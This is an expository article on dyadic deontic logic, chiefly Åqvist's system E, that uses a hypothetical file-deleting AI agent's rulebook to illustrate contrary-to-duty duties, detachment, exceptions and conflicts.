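# Checking an AI system's written rules with dyadic deontic logic: duties that apply after a violation, exceptions and conflicts

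## What is a contrary-to-duty rule, and why is it hard to formalise?

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Writing rules as formulas lets people use calculation to answer questions about them, such as whether two rules contradict each other. Philosophers developed deontic logic mostly with morality and law in mind, but the written rules that developers give to AI systems also consist of duties, permissions, conditions and exceptions, and they raise the same questions.

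A contrary-to-duty rule applies when someone has already broken another rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her". A library's fine for late books is another. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) mentions one in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. We have such rules because people do neglect their duties, and it still matters what they do next. An AI system may also do something forbidden, and a rulebook that covers only good behaviour gives it no guidance once it has.

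Take an AI agent that can read, change and delete a company's files. Its developer writes three rules:

- **R1.** The agent must not delete files without approval.
- **R2.** If it does delete files without approval, it must report the deletion.
- **R3.** If it does not, it must not file a deletion report.

(R3 is there to keep false alarms out of the log.) Now suppose that the agent has in fact deleted some files without approval. Write u for "the agent deletes files without approval", r for "the agent files a deletion report", and ¬ for "not". The notation O(B/A) means that B is obligatory, given A, and A is the trigger of the rule. A duty without a trigger is simply O(B). The rules and the fact are then:

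O(¬u),  O(r/u),  O(¬r/¬u),  u

R2 is the contrary-to-duty rule because it applies when R1 is violated. An ordinary reader would accept all four sentences together, but it is hard to explain what the stroke in O(r/u) means. No arrangement of the existing parts a logician would naturally try first, an unconditional "it is obligatory that" and an ordinary "if", correctly expresses the conditional duty.

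### Worlds, models and countermodels

Logicians explain obligation using possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could be. Only u and r matter for the agent, and each can be true or false, so four worlds cover every case. A model is a set of worlds with information about which are acceptable, or which are better than others.

A set of sentences is satisfiable, or consistent, if all of them are true at some world of some model. The set entails a further sentence if that sentence is true at every world of every model where the whole set is true. To show that a sentence does not follow, one gives a countermodel, which is a model with a world where the premises are true and the supposed conclusion is false. Premises entail a conclusion exactly when no countermodel exists, so a procedure that searches for models can test both consistency and entailment.

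### Chisholm's four sentences

Standard deontic logic is, by the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the most cited and most studied system in the field. It has a single operator O that applies to one sentence at a time. Each world comes with a set of worlds that are acceptable from its standpoint, and this set is never empty. Op is true at a world if p is true at all the worlds acceptable from there. Two principles matter for what follows:

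- **K:** from O(p → q) and Op, infer Oq.
- **D:** Op and O¬p are never both true.

The arrow is the "if" of elementary logic, so p → q is false only where p is true and q is false. K holds because q is true in every world where both p → q and p are true. D holds because there is always at least one acceptable world, and p cannot be both true and false in it.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man named Jones. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. If we replace "goes" with "deletes nothing without approval" and "tells them he is coming" with "files no report", these four sentences become R1, R3, R2 and the fact u, in that order.

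The most literal translation follows the English word order. In R3's counterpart the "ought" stands in front of the whole conditional; in R2's counterpart it stands inside, after the "if". This gives:

1. O¬u (R1)
2. O(¬u → ¬r) (R3)
3. u → Or (R2)
4. u (the fact)
5. O¬r, from 1 and 2 by K
6. Or, from 3 and 4
7. Contradiction, from 5 and 6 by D

So the agent must report the deletion and must not report it, and standard deontic logic has no model in which lines 1 to 4 are all true. Since lines 1 to 3 are inconsistent with u, they entail ¬u. A developer who wrote R1, R2 and R3 in this form could therefore prove from the rules alone that the agent never deletes files without approval, but rules alone cannot establish whether an agent follows them.

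The duty in line 5 follows from another duty and a conditional duty, a step called deontic detachment. The duty in line 6 follows from a fact and a conditional duty, which is called factual detachment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, accepting both without restriction produces the clash, and researchers disagreed over which to keep. Loewer and Belzer argue in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that the conditional operators used by each side capture only part of what "ought" means.

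Giving up D does not help here, though some philosophers would drop it anyway because they think genuine moral dilemmas exist. Without D the set is consistent, but Or and O¬r still follow from it, and the original four sentences do not seem to describe a dilemma. K also still applies. Since anything follows from r and ¬r together, Oq follows from Or and O¬r for any q. The agent would be obliged both to delete every file it can reach and to leave every file alone. Hilpinen and McNamara (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call this deontic explosion and judge that it makes a logic that admits conflicts useless as soon as one occurs.

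### Moving the operator

The problem may lie in how the rules were translated into logic. The "ought" in each of the two conditionals can go outside or inside the conditional, which gives four combinations. Benzmüller and colleagues tested all four in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks proofs and can search for countermodels. The table restates their results for the agent's rules. In every row, R1 is O¬u and the fact is u.

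| R3 | R2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬u → ¬r) | u → Or | the four sentences are inconsistent |
| O(¬u → ¬r) | O(u → r) | R2 follows from R1 |
| ¬u → O¬r | u → Or | R3 follows from the fact u |
| ¬u → O¬r | O(u → r) | R2 follows from R1, and R3 from u |

Three of the four translations avoid the contradiction, but in each of them the sentences are no longer independent. If R1 holds, u is false at every acceptable world, so u → r is true at all of them and O(u → r) follows. O(u → ¬r) follows for the same reason. Translated as O(u → r), the contrary-to-duty rule therefore adds nothing to R1, because forbidding unapproved deletion already commits the developer to both "if the agent deletes files, it must report it" and "if the agent deletes files, it must conceal it". R3 also loses its independence when its "ought" moves inside the conditional, because once u is true, any conditional that begins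 with ¬u is true, whatever comes after the arrow.

The third row has another problem. In that row, Or follows from the fact, and together with O¬u it yields O(¬u ∧ r), where ∧ is "and". This means the agent ought to leave the files alone and also report having deleted them. That is not a contradiction, but R1 and R2 were not meant to require it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this problem as the "pragmatic oddity", and it also occurs in the first row.

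Choosing translations row by row also has a practical problem. In 2002 José Carmo and Andrew Jones required of any solution, among other things, that the two conditional duties have the same logical form and that the form of a sentence not depend on the other sentences around it. The first and last rows break the first requirement. The second is important for machine checking, because a person or program translating a long rulebook has to take one rule at a time and cannot revise the translation of R2 whenever someone adds another rule.

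The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an almost universal conclusion by now that no combination of a one-place "ought" and the elementary "if" can express a contrary-to-duty rule. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) still use these simpler ingredients in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, where they treat duties as constraints in answer set programming, a style of programming with logical rules. In their encoding, O(p → q) and p → Oq become the same constraint and differ only in the world at which one evaluates p. They report that this resolves the old paradoxes.

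### Gentle murder

In 1984 James Forrester found an even simpler case. It consists of two rules, *Smith must not murder Jones* and *If Smith does murder Jones, he must do so gently*, and the fact that Smith murders Jones. *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”* (1986) restates the rules in nearly these words.

With the "ought" inside the conditional, it follows that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. A gentle murder is a murder, and in standard deontic logic whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first rule. Chisholm's set is consistent when both "oughts" are inside the conditionals, but R3 then becomes redundant. Forrester's case has no counterpart to R3, and putting the "ought" inside the conditional still produces a contradiction.

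Rules that limit damage often have the same structure as the gentle-murder example. One such rule is "If the agent deletes files without approval, it must do so in a way that allows recovery", because an agent that deletes files recoverably still deletes them.

### From two grades to an ordering

These cases all go wrong because standard deontic logic only divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable. R1 makes every world with an unapproved deletion unacceptable, so a world where the agent deletes files and reports it has the same status as one where it deletes files and keeps quiet. R2 describes the best thing to do once R1 has been violated, so formalising it requires ranking the first of these worlds above the second.

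Lewis (2000), in a 1974 essay reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, uses robbery as an example. It ought not to be that you are robbed, so it ought not to be that you are robbed and then helped. Yet given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. The robbery rules out the best possibilities, and the worlds where you are helped are "the best of a bad lot" among those that remain. Lewis concluded that the models had to contain comparisons between worlds, not just a division into ideal and less-than-ideal ones.

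He was not the first to do this, and credited Bengt Hansson, Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen, and Bas van Fraassen with versions of the same idea. In *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, Parent (2021) traces the approach to work by Sven Danielsson in 1968 and by Hansson in 1969. They ordered the worlds from better to worse and took O(B/A) to mean that B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. This makes conditional duty a basic two-place notion, rather than a combination of an "ought" and an "if".

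One can also give standard deontic logic an ordering of worlds, but its one-place O depends only on the best worlds, so the ranking of the others has no effect. The trigger makes the lower ranks matter, because it excludes every world where A is false before one looks for the best.

Parent gives a four-world model of Chisholm's sentences, which carries over directly to the agent. The best world has no unapproved deletion and no report. The worst has a deletion and no report. In between are the world with a deletion and a report, and the world with a report but no deletion. Now go through the rules:

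- The best world overall has no unapproved deletion, so O(¬u) is true.
- The best of the worlds with a deletion is the one with a report, so O(r/u) is true.
- The best of the worlds without one has no report, so O(¬r/¬u) is true.

All three rules hold throughout the model, including at the two worlds where u is true, so the rules and the fact are consistent. The four sentences are also independent, meaning that none follows from the other three, because each has a countermodel where it is false and the others are true. In the ranking, swapping the two worlds with a deletion makes only R2 fail, and swapping the two worlds without a deletion makes only R3 fail. Moving the world with a reported deletion to the top makes only R1 fail. In the original model, the fact is false at the worlds without a deletion, while all three rules still hold there.

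The contradiction does not arise because factual detachment no longer holds in general. We cannot infer O(r) from u and O(r/u), since the best worlds overall are still those with no deletion and no report, whatever the agent has done. But if the duty to report never becomes unconditional, it is unclear how it guides an agent that has just deleted the files. The usual answer is to allow the inference only when u is settled, meaning that it can in some sense no longer be changed.

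With three rules and two letters, anyone can check all this on paper. Two letters give four worlds, which can be ranked in 75 ways if ties are allowed. A third letter gives eight worlds and 545,835 rankings, and a set of rules for a working AI system needs many more letters than that. A mechanical check is still possible in principle, since Spohn (1975), in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*, proved Hansson's logic decidable. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024), in *Dyadic Obligations*, gave a procedure for system E, the weakest logic of this family, that ends with either a proof or a countermodel of modest size. The practical question is whether a program can take rules like R1 to R3 and report whether they fit together and, if not, where they fail to.

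## How does Åqvist's system E represent conditional duties?

In the 1980s the logician Lennart Åqvist built a family of formal systems on Hansson's ordering of worlds. The weakest, E, has a language for writing rules and facts, a class of models that determines which formulas are true, and a list of axioms that yields exactly the formulas true in all the models.

### Language and models

The formulas of E contain letters such as u and r, the ordinary connectives, the conditional duty O(B/A), and one new operator, □A, "A is settled". ◇A, "A is possible", abbreviates ¬□¬A, and P(B/A), "B is permitted, given A", abbreviates ¬O(¬B/A). Formulas can nest freely, so a duty can stand inside an "if" or behind a □. Parent notes in the 2021 survey that Hansson's own language had neither □ nor such combinations. We can use □ to record what words mean. For example, if d stands for "the agent deletes files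 recoverably but without approval", then □(d → u) records that such a deletion is still an unapproved deletion.

A preference model has three components:

- W, a set of possible worlds with at least one member;
- ≻, a relation between worlds, where x ≻ y means that x is better than y;
- V, a valuation, which fixes the letters that are true at each world.

The connectives work as usual, world by world. The other two operators have these truth conditions:

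- □A is true at a world x if A is true at every world in W.
- O(B/A) is true at a world x if B is true at every world in best(A).

A world belongs to the set best(A) exactly when A is true there and no other world where A is true is better. Neither condition depends on the world x, so a duty holds at all the worlds of a model or at none of them. This means that an agent that breaks a rule does not change which duties hold.

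E places no conditions on ≻. Two worlds may be incomparable, with neither better than the other and no tie between them. Betterness may also run in a circle, with x better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. If those three are the only A-worlds, none of them is best, and best(A) is empty. O(B/A) is then true for every B, because there is no best A-world where B could fail. The same happens when A is impossible. An empty best(A) causes the trouble in the data-protection case below.

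"Best" could also mean at least as good as every other A-world, which is stricter. If the only two A-worlds are incomparable, both are best in the sense used here, but neither is in the stricter sense. The choice makes no difference to what one can prove in E, according to the completeness results in Parent and Benzmüller (2023), *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*.

### R1 to R3 in two worlds

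The four-world ranking showed that R1 to R3 and the fact u are consistent, but two worlds are enough. Suppose world 1 has no unapproved deletion and no report, world 2 has an unapproved deletion and a report, and world 1 is better. R1 and R3 hold because world 1 is the best world overall and the only one without an unapproved deletion. R2 holds because world 2 is the only world with an unapproved deletion, and it contains a report. The fact u is true in world 2. Ciabattoni and colleagues obtain a model of the same shape for the gentle murder.

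A model that proves the rules consistent also makes some statements true that the rules do not entail. In this model the agent reports every deletion, so □(u → r) holds and the agent cannot break R2. If we add a world 3, worse than the other two, where the agent deletes files without reporting it, □(u → r) no longer holds. World 2 is still the best world with a deletion, so all three rules still hold. The agent breaks both R1 and R2 at world 3, so the rules are also consistent with an agent that deletes files without reporting it.

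### The axioms

E has two rules of inference. From A and A → B we can infer B, and if A is a theorem, so is □A. The axioms are those of ordinary propositional logic plus the following.

| Name | Axiom | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | □(A → B) → (□A → □B); □A → A; ◇A → □◇A | The consequences of settled things are settled; what is settled is true; what is possible is settled to be possible. |
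| COK | O(B → C/A) → (O(B/A) → O(C/A)) | Under one trigger, duties combine: if "B only with C" and B are both obligatory, so is C. |
| Id | O(A/A) | Given A, A is obligatory. |
| Sh | O(C/A ∧ B) → O(B → C/A) | Part of a trigger can move into the duty as an "if". |
| Ext | □(A ↔ B) → (O(C/A) ↔ O(C/B)) | Triggers that coincide in every possible world trigger the same duties. |
| Abs | O(B/A) → □O(B/A) | The duties are the same in every possible world. |
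| O-Nec | □A → O(A/B) | What is settled is obligatory under every trigger. |

Most of these follow directly from the truth conditions, but Sh needs a short argument. Suppose that C is true at all the best worlds where A and B both hold, and take any best A-world. If B is false there, then B → C is true. If B is true there, the world is an (A ∧ B)-world. No (A ∧ B)-world is better, because no A-world is better. It is therefore one of the best (A ∧ B)-worlds, so C is true there, and so is B → C.

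Applying Sh to R2 yields O(u → r), the translation that R1 made redundant in standard deontic logic. In E, O(u → r) does not entail R2, so the two-place operator keeps information that the older translation lost.

### The disputed axiom

Substituting u for A in Id gives O(u/u), which means that if the agent deletes files without approval, it ought to delete files without approval. Critics have often cited this as an objection to the whole family of logics. In *Why be Afraid of Identity?*, Parent traces their unease to two features of the axiom. It holds for any A, and it seems to derive a duty from a fact, which would violate David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is".

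Some logicians tried to block the axiom by requiring the trigger to come before the duty, but many contrary-to-duty rules have no such time gap. Prakken and Sergot's *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* (1997) gives the example of a holiday cottage's regulations: there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. The fence and its colour are there at the same time, as are an agent's deletion of files and the way it deletes them.

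Prakken and Sergot instead defend Id by appealing to the truth condition. O(u/u) means only that the best worlds with an unapproved deletion are worlds with an unapproved deletion. A world would violate it only if u were both true and false there. They consider it no worse than O(⊤), the duty that a tautology be true, which is valid in standard deontic logic.

With Id, E lets us derive O(A) only from □A, which means that A is something nobody can change. If a true trigger were enough to make a duty unconditional, Id would let us derive O(u) from u, and every misdeed would be obligatory. O-Nec also takes us from □A to O(A) directly, with ⊤ as its trigger, so deleting Id would not remove this result.

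Carmo and Jones object to this result because they hold that a genuine obligation is one that somebody could violate, so nothing unalterable can be obligatory. Parent grants that it sounds odd to call something unalterable obligatory, but he explains the oddity by how people use "ought" in conversation. Telling someone that they ought to do something suggests that they might not do it. On this view, the suggestion is not part of what the sentence means, so the logic need not reproduce it.

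The reply seems good enough for a logic of rules, but anyone who prints a list of the agent's duties given u will have to filter out the deletion itself. Id is valid because the best A-worlds in the models are A-worlds. Prakken and Sergot also trace deontic detachment back to this feature, so giving it up would be a bigger problem than having to filter the list.

### The four systems

The stronger systems restrict the ranking. The restrictions are easiest to state with the relation "at least as good as"; x is better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x.

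- **Limited:** whenever A is true somewhere, there is a best A-world.
- **Smooth:** every A-world is either a best A-world or worse than one.
- **Transitive:** if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- **Total:** of any two worlds, one is at least as good as the other.

The conditions in the table follow Rozplokhas (2024), *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*. Smoothness implies limitedness, so the table marks both for any system that requires smoothness.

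| System | Limited | Smooth | Transitive | Total | Axioms added to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | no | no | no | no | none |
| F | yes | no | no | no | D* |
| F+(CM) | yes | yes | yes | no | D*, CM |
| G | yes | yes | yes | yes | D*, RM |

**D\*** is ◇A → (O(B/A) → P(B/A)). If a trigger is possible, whatever is obligatory under it is also permitted, so B and ¬B are never both obligatory under it. In a finite model, limitedness is equivalent to having no cycles of betterness.

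**CM**, for "cautious monotony", is (O(B/A) ∧ O(C/A)) → O(C/A ∧ B). Under CM, complying with one duty leaves the other duties with the same trigger in place. F does not guarantee this. Consider three worlds in which the agent has deleted files. In the first, it reports the deletion and stops deleting; in the second, it stops but does not report; in the third, it reports but keeps deleting. Suppose the first is better than the second and the second is better than the third, but the first and third are incomparable. Only the first world is best overall, so given a deletion, the agent must report and must stop. But among the worlds with a report, both the first and the third are best, so an agent that has reported no longer has a duty to stop. Transitivity would rank the first world above the third, and the duty to stop would remain.

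**RM**, for "rational monotony", is (P(B/A) ∧ O(C/A)) → O(C/A ∧ B). It means that making use of a permission leaves the other duties in place. Suppose that after a deletion the agent may restore the files itself, and compare three worlds: it reports without restoring, it restores without reporting, or it does both. The first is better than the second, and the third is incomparable with either. The best worlds are then the first and the third. Reporting is obligatory because both contain a report, and restoring is permitted because the agent restores the files in the third. But if we consider only the worlds where the agent restores the files, the second and third are both best, so reporting is no longer obligatory. F+(CM) allows this ranking. G does not, because the third world can be among the best in G only if it ties with the first, which makes it better than the second.

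Authors differ slightly in how they set up these systems. Parent and Benzmüller require only smoothness for F+(CM), because transitivity alone adds no theorems with this notion of "best". Each system still proves everything that the systems above it in the table prove. A proof in E is therefore valid in all four systems, and a countermodel that meets the conditions of G refutes a claim in all four. The two-world model of R1 to R3 meets those conditions, so the agent's rules are consistent in all four systems.

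G has the most stable duties, which may make it appealing for a rulebook, but its totality assumption is strong. A developer would have to accept that leaking one customer's address is better than, worse than, or exactly as bad as an hour without service. Prakken and Sergot consider this assumption inappropriate, and philosophers and economists have also questioned transitivity. Rozplokhas cites these doubts as the reason E and F remain important for reasoning about norms.

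### Three kinds of detachment

Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist’s Systems* (2025), distinguish three ways of getting from O(B/A) to the plain duty O(B), according to what one must know about the trigger:

- **Factual detachment:** from O(B/A) and A, infer O(B).
- **Strong factual detachment:** from O(B/A) and □A, infer O(B).
- **Deontic detachment:** from O(B/A) and O(A), infer O(B).

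E supports the second and the third. Strong factual detachment needs only Ext:

1. □A (premise)
2. O(B/A) (premise)
3. □(A ↔ ⊤), from 1, because a settled sentence and a tautology are true in the same worlds
4. O(B/⊤), from 2 and 3 by Ext

Line 4 is O(B) written in full. Deontic detachment uses Sh and COK:

1. O(A/⊤) (premise)
2. O(B/A) (premise)
3. O(B/⊤ ∧ A), from 2 by Ext
4. O(A → B/⊤), from 3 by Sh
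5. O(B/⊤), from 1 and 4 by COK

Factual detachment fails because u and O(r/u) can both be true while O(r) is false, as in the earlier example of the agent's rules. The two-world model is also a countermodel, and because it meets the conditions of G, the inference fails in all four systems. O(¬r) does follow from R1 and R3 by deontic detachment, and it remains true at world 2, after the agent has deleted the files.

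Prakken and Sergot do not regard the failure as a defect. They treat the trigger as a context that belongs to the duty. The duty to paint the fence white holds in the context of having a fence, and it does not replace the duty not to have one. Someone with a white fence has complied with one rule and broken the other, and still has to pay any fine for the fence. If both duties became unconditional, they would appear to conflict, and one would have to override the other.

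The same view leads Prakken and Sergot to doubt the translation of rules like R3. They compare R3 to "if there is no dog, there must be no warning sign", from a set of rules that also forbids dogs and requires a sign if there is a dog. On a plausible reading, they argue, the mere absence of a dog is enough to create the duty, so the rule needs a different conditional, one that allows factual detachment. R2 and R3 would then have different logical forms, which Carmo and Jones's requirements rule out. Prakken and Sergot accept this because they consider only R2 a contrary-to-duty rule. It is a drawback for someone translating a long rulebook, who would have to sort the rules into kinds before translating any of them.

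Strong factual detachment can be used instead, but it depends on what "settled" means. Prakken and Sergot insist on an objective sense. An agent that has decided to delete the files has not made the deletion unavoidable, so R1 still binds it. A deletion that happened yesterday is settled, and the duty to report it can become unconditional. This works because the report comes after the deletion. It does not work for the rule that any deletion must be recoverable, because once a deletion is settled, so is whether it was recoverable, and the rule can no longer guide the agent's decision.

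### Unlawful data and an explosion of duties

Treating a violation as settled has another drawback, which Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent illustrate with an example based on the GDPR. Let l stand for "the company processes the personal data lawfully" and e for "the company erases the data".

- Article 5 requires lawful processing: O(l).
- Article 17 requires erasure after unlawful processing: O(e/¬l).
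- An agreement with the customer requires the company to keep data that it processes lawfully: O(¬e/l).
- The company has in fact processed some data unlawfully.

These rules have the same structure as R1 to R3, with erasing in place of reporting. A lawyer would conclude that the company must erase the data. If we write the fact as ¬l, O(e) does not follow, because factual detachment fails. If we write it as □¬l, strong factual detachment gives O(e), but deontic detachment gives O(¬e) from the first and third rules.

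In F and G these two duties contradict D*, so the whole set is inconsistent and everything follows from it. E does not have D*, and the set is consistent there. But in every model of the set, no world is best overall. One such model has three worlds with unlawful processing, each better than the next in a circle. Every sentence of the form O(B) is true in such a model, so the company would have to erase the data, keep them, and publish them on its website. This is deontic explosion again, with COK in place of K.

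In E, O(e) follows from Article 5 and the settled violation, without Article 17 or the agreement, because O-Nec turns □¬l into O(¬l), which conflicts with O(l). A program that traced the duty to erase back to its grounds could therefore return Article 5 and leave out Article 17, the rule that creates the duty.

One remedy is to remove O(l) from the set once its violation is settled. Prakken and Sergot treat a broken promise this way, and after the breach they drop the sentence that the promise ought to be kept. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent see the appeal, since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, but someone would then have to revise the rules after every violation, using tools from the theory of belief change. An auditor would also no longer be able to identify ¬l as a violation of O(l), because Ciabattoni and her colleagues express a violation as a duty together with its trigger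 and the failure to fulfil it, and the duty would be missing.

### The detached ought

Their own solution starts from an ambiguity that the logician David Makinson pointed out in the phrase "B is obligatory". It can mean that B is obligatory given no information about the world, given complete information, or given the information at hand. In E, O(B) has the first meaning. The second is of no use here because, as Parent shows, it makes everything that is the case obligatory, and nothing else. If the trigger describes the actual world completely, that world is the only one where the trigger is true, so it is also the best one.

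For the third meaning Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent define a new operator, the "detached ought". They write it as O with a star and with the trigger as a subscript; here O\*[A] B stands for "B is now obligatory, because of A". It is true at a world if five conditions hold:

1. O(B/A) is true: there is such a conditional duty.
2. A is true at that world: the trigger has occurred.
3. ◇(A ∧ B) is true: the agent can still comply.
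4. ◇(A ∧ ¬B) is true: the agent can still fail to comply.
5. ◇¬A is true: the trigger might not have occurred.

The first two conditions build in factual detachment. The fourth prevents Id from making a deletion a duty. O(u/u) is valid and u may be true, but u ∧ ¬u is impossible, so O\*[u] u is never true. The fifth rules out ⊤ as a trigger, since a duty without a condition needs no detaching.

In the three-world model, the agent can delete nothing, delete and report, or delete without reporting. O\*[u] r is true at both worlds with a deletion, so the agent must now report. O(¬r) is also true there, but the two no longer conflict because they contain different operators. O(¬r) describes what the rules require of an agent about which we know nothing, while O\*[u] r describes what they require of one that has deleted the files. The detached duty fails in the smaller, two-world model because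 that model has no world with an unreported deletion, which makes the fourth condition false.

R1 to R3 don't settle whether an unreported deletion is possible, so the operator's user has to add ◇(u ∧ r) and ◇(u ∧ ¬r) to the premises. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent add the corresponding sentences to the GDPR rules, so that the duty to erase follows from the unlawful processing and Article 17. The operator's five conditions are all formulas of E, so O\*[A] B is only an abbreviation, and a program that can decide questions in E can also decide questions about detached duties. Carmo and Jones use a more elaborate logic with separate basic operators for actual and primary obligation. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) uses that logic alongside E.

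The subscript affects which duties follow from the definition. Åqvist had earlier proposed a similar definition without one, on which B is obligatory if some true sentence A makes O(B/A) true. Parent tested that earlier definition on the dog and the warning sign. At a world with a dog, the sign is obligatory because of the dog, but its absence is also obligatory because of a more general truth, such as the fact that the tenant rents the flat.

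The detached ought labels such duties but does not remove them. Suppose the agent deletes files on a Tuesday, and the day makes no difference to the ranking. The best Tuesday worlds contain no deletion and no report, so the agent ought not to report, given that it is Tuesday. It also ought to report, given that it has deleted files. A reader can see which duty matters, but a program needs a criterion, and the natural one is that more specific information should prevail. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent therefore define a "deliberative obligation", in which a norm with a more specific trigger can override a more general one. This gives the expected answers for the GDPR rules. With no violation on record, the company ought to process the data lawfully and keep them. Once it has processed them unlawfully, it ought to erase them.

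## How does system E handle rules with exceptions?

R1 forbids the agent to delete files without approval, but in an emergency there may be no time to ask. Writing m for "malware is spreading", the developer adds a fourth rule:

- **R4.** If malware is spreading, the agent must delete at once, approved or not: O(u/m).

(Strictly, the formula requires a deletion without approval. The difference does not matter here, since "at once" leaves no time to get one.)

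R4 is an exception to R1. Many logics cannot express such exceptions because they contain a principle called strengthening of the antecedent, which lets us infer O(B/A ∧ C) from O(B/A). With this principle, R1 would yield O(¬u/m), the opposite of R4. E lacks the principle, as a model with two worlds shows. In world 1 there is no malware and no deletion. In world 2 malware is spreading and the agent deletes files without approval. World 1 is better. R1 holds because world 1 is the best world overall. World 2 is the only world with malware, so R4 holds and O(¬u/m) is false. The model also meets the conditions of G, so the principle fails in all four systems.

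Ciabattoni and colleagues consider this failure and the failure of factual detachment, taken together, to be the main formal feature expected of a rule that allows exceptions. They also cite the philosopher Carlos Alchourrón, who argued that preference models handle such rules better than models without a ranking.

### What silence costs

Now suppose world 2 is a Tuesday instead of a day with malware, and the rest of the model stays the same. R1 still holds, but O(¬u/t), where t means "it is Tuesday", is false. So R1 does not entail that the agent must leave the files alone on Tuesdays. In E, any circumstance not mentioned in the rules, such as its being Tuesday, might be an exception.

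R2 has the same weakness. O(r/m) does not follow from R1, R2 and R4, although one would expect the agent to report a deletion that it carries out because of malware. Take three worlds, from best to worst: no malware and no deletion; no malware and a reported deletion; malware and an unreported deletion. R2 holds because the best world with a deletion contains a report, but O(r/m) fails because the deletion goes unreported in the only world with malware.

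In system G, axiom RM can carry a rule over to an irrelevant circumstance. It derives O(¬u/t) from R1 and P(t), the odd-sounding premise that it is permitted to be Tuesday. Prakken and Sergot note that this inference depends on a total ordering, which they reject. The developer would also need a permission like P(t) for every irrelevant circumstance and for combinations of them, since permitting two things separately does not permit them together.

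Another way is to record the day as settled. Ext then gives O(¬u/t) from □t and R1 in any of the systems. But settling a circumstance carries every plain duty over to it, including any that an exception was supposed to suspend. If we record the malware as settled in the same way, R4 yields O(u), which conflicts with O(¬u). The rules are then inconsistent in F and the systems above it, and in E every plain duty follows, as in the data-protection case.

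### Exception or violation?

Suppose the agent deletes files without approval while malware is spreading. R4 requires this, so an auditor should not record a violation. But in E, a violation of R1 is the formula O(¬u) ∧ u, which is true both here and when the agent deletes files for no reason.

The form of a rule also doesn't show whether it is an exception to R1 or a duty that applies after R1 is violated. R4 and the earlier rule that any unapproved deletion must be recoverable, O(d/u), both have narrower triggers than R1, and both require something incompatible with ¬u. But R4 suspends R1, while the rule about recoverable deletion applies to an agent that has broken R1 and leaves R1 in force.

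Prakken and Sergot show the difference by adding a line to their holiday-cottage regulations saying that there may be a fence if the cottage is by the sea. A seaside owner who puts up a fence breaks no rule, but an inland owner still owes any fine for a fence, even a white one. Some logicians had tried to treat contrary-to-duty rules as exceptions, so that the rule about colour would defeat the ban on fences. Prakken and Sergot object that such a logic cannot express why the inland owner owes the fine.

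Van der Torre and Tan (1995) named the two cases in *Cancelling and overshadowing*. A duty is cancelled when another conditional duty overrides it, and overshadowed when someone violates it. R4 cancels R1 during an outbreak, whereas an unjustified deletion only overshadows R1, which remains in force. Van der Torre and Tan argue that an adequate analysis of Chisholm's and Forrester's puzzles needs this distinction.

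Prakken and Sergot conclude that Hansson's kind of logic suits contrary-to-duty rules but does not represent duties with exceptions, by which they mean what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties. For example, if you have promised to visit a friend for tea, you ought to go unless your mother falls ill and needs you more. If you know only about the promise, you can provisionally conclude that you ought to go. A logic of such duties should therefore let us provisionally infer O(B) from A and O(B/A).

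They see no way to get this step from a ranking of worlds except by assuming that the actual world is as good as the premises allow. In the case of R4, malware is spreading, so the assumption makes the actual world one of the best worlds with malware, and in those worlds the agent deletes files. It follows that the agent *does* delete files, but not that it *ought* to. The objection seems right, but it concerns detachment and leaves open whether a ranking could at least give the correct conditional duties.

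### The prohibited exception

The philosopher John Horty doubted this, and Parent (2026) sets out his objections in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*. They start from three rules of etiquette: you ought not to eat with your fingers; you ought to put your napkin on your lap; and if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers. Someone who knows only the ban on fingers should conclude that it covers asparagus too, and should withdraw that conclusion on learning the third rule. They should still conclude that the napkin goes on the lap when asparagus is served. This requires a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. E is monotonic, so whatever follows from some premises still follows when we add more.

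Horty's other objection concerns a conclusion that E does draw. Applied to the agent, it runs as follows:

1. O(¬u) (R1)
2. O(u/m) (R4)
3. O(m → u), from 2 by Ext and Sh
4. O(¬m), from 1 and 3 by O-Nec and COK

Line 4 is acceptable because malware is bad anyway. But suppose the exception is instead "If a customer asks for erasure, the agent must delete that customer's files at once". The same steps then imply that customers ought not to ask. If the developer also writes that customers may ask, the rulebook becomes inconsistent in E and in every stronger system, although an ordinary reader would find nothing wrong with it. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception, in which something becomes forbidden merely because it is an exception. Horty likewise did not think that being served cold asparagus "should force us to consider nonideal worlds".

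This is the more damaging objection for anyone who wants to check a rulebook by machine. A developer can make up for a missing inference by adding another rule, but the prohibited exception makes a program report a conflict where there is none.

### Staying within E

Ciabattoni and colleagues accept much of this. They maintain that E provides "a minimal account of exceptions", but agree that a better account would combine the betterness ranking with a second ranking by normality. Tan and van der Torre (1995) had already proposed such a pair in *DefDiode*, using one relation for the deontic puzzles and the other for exceptions.

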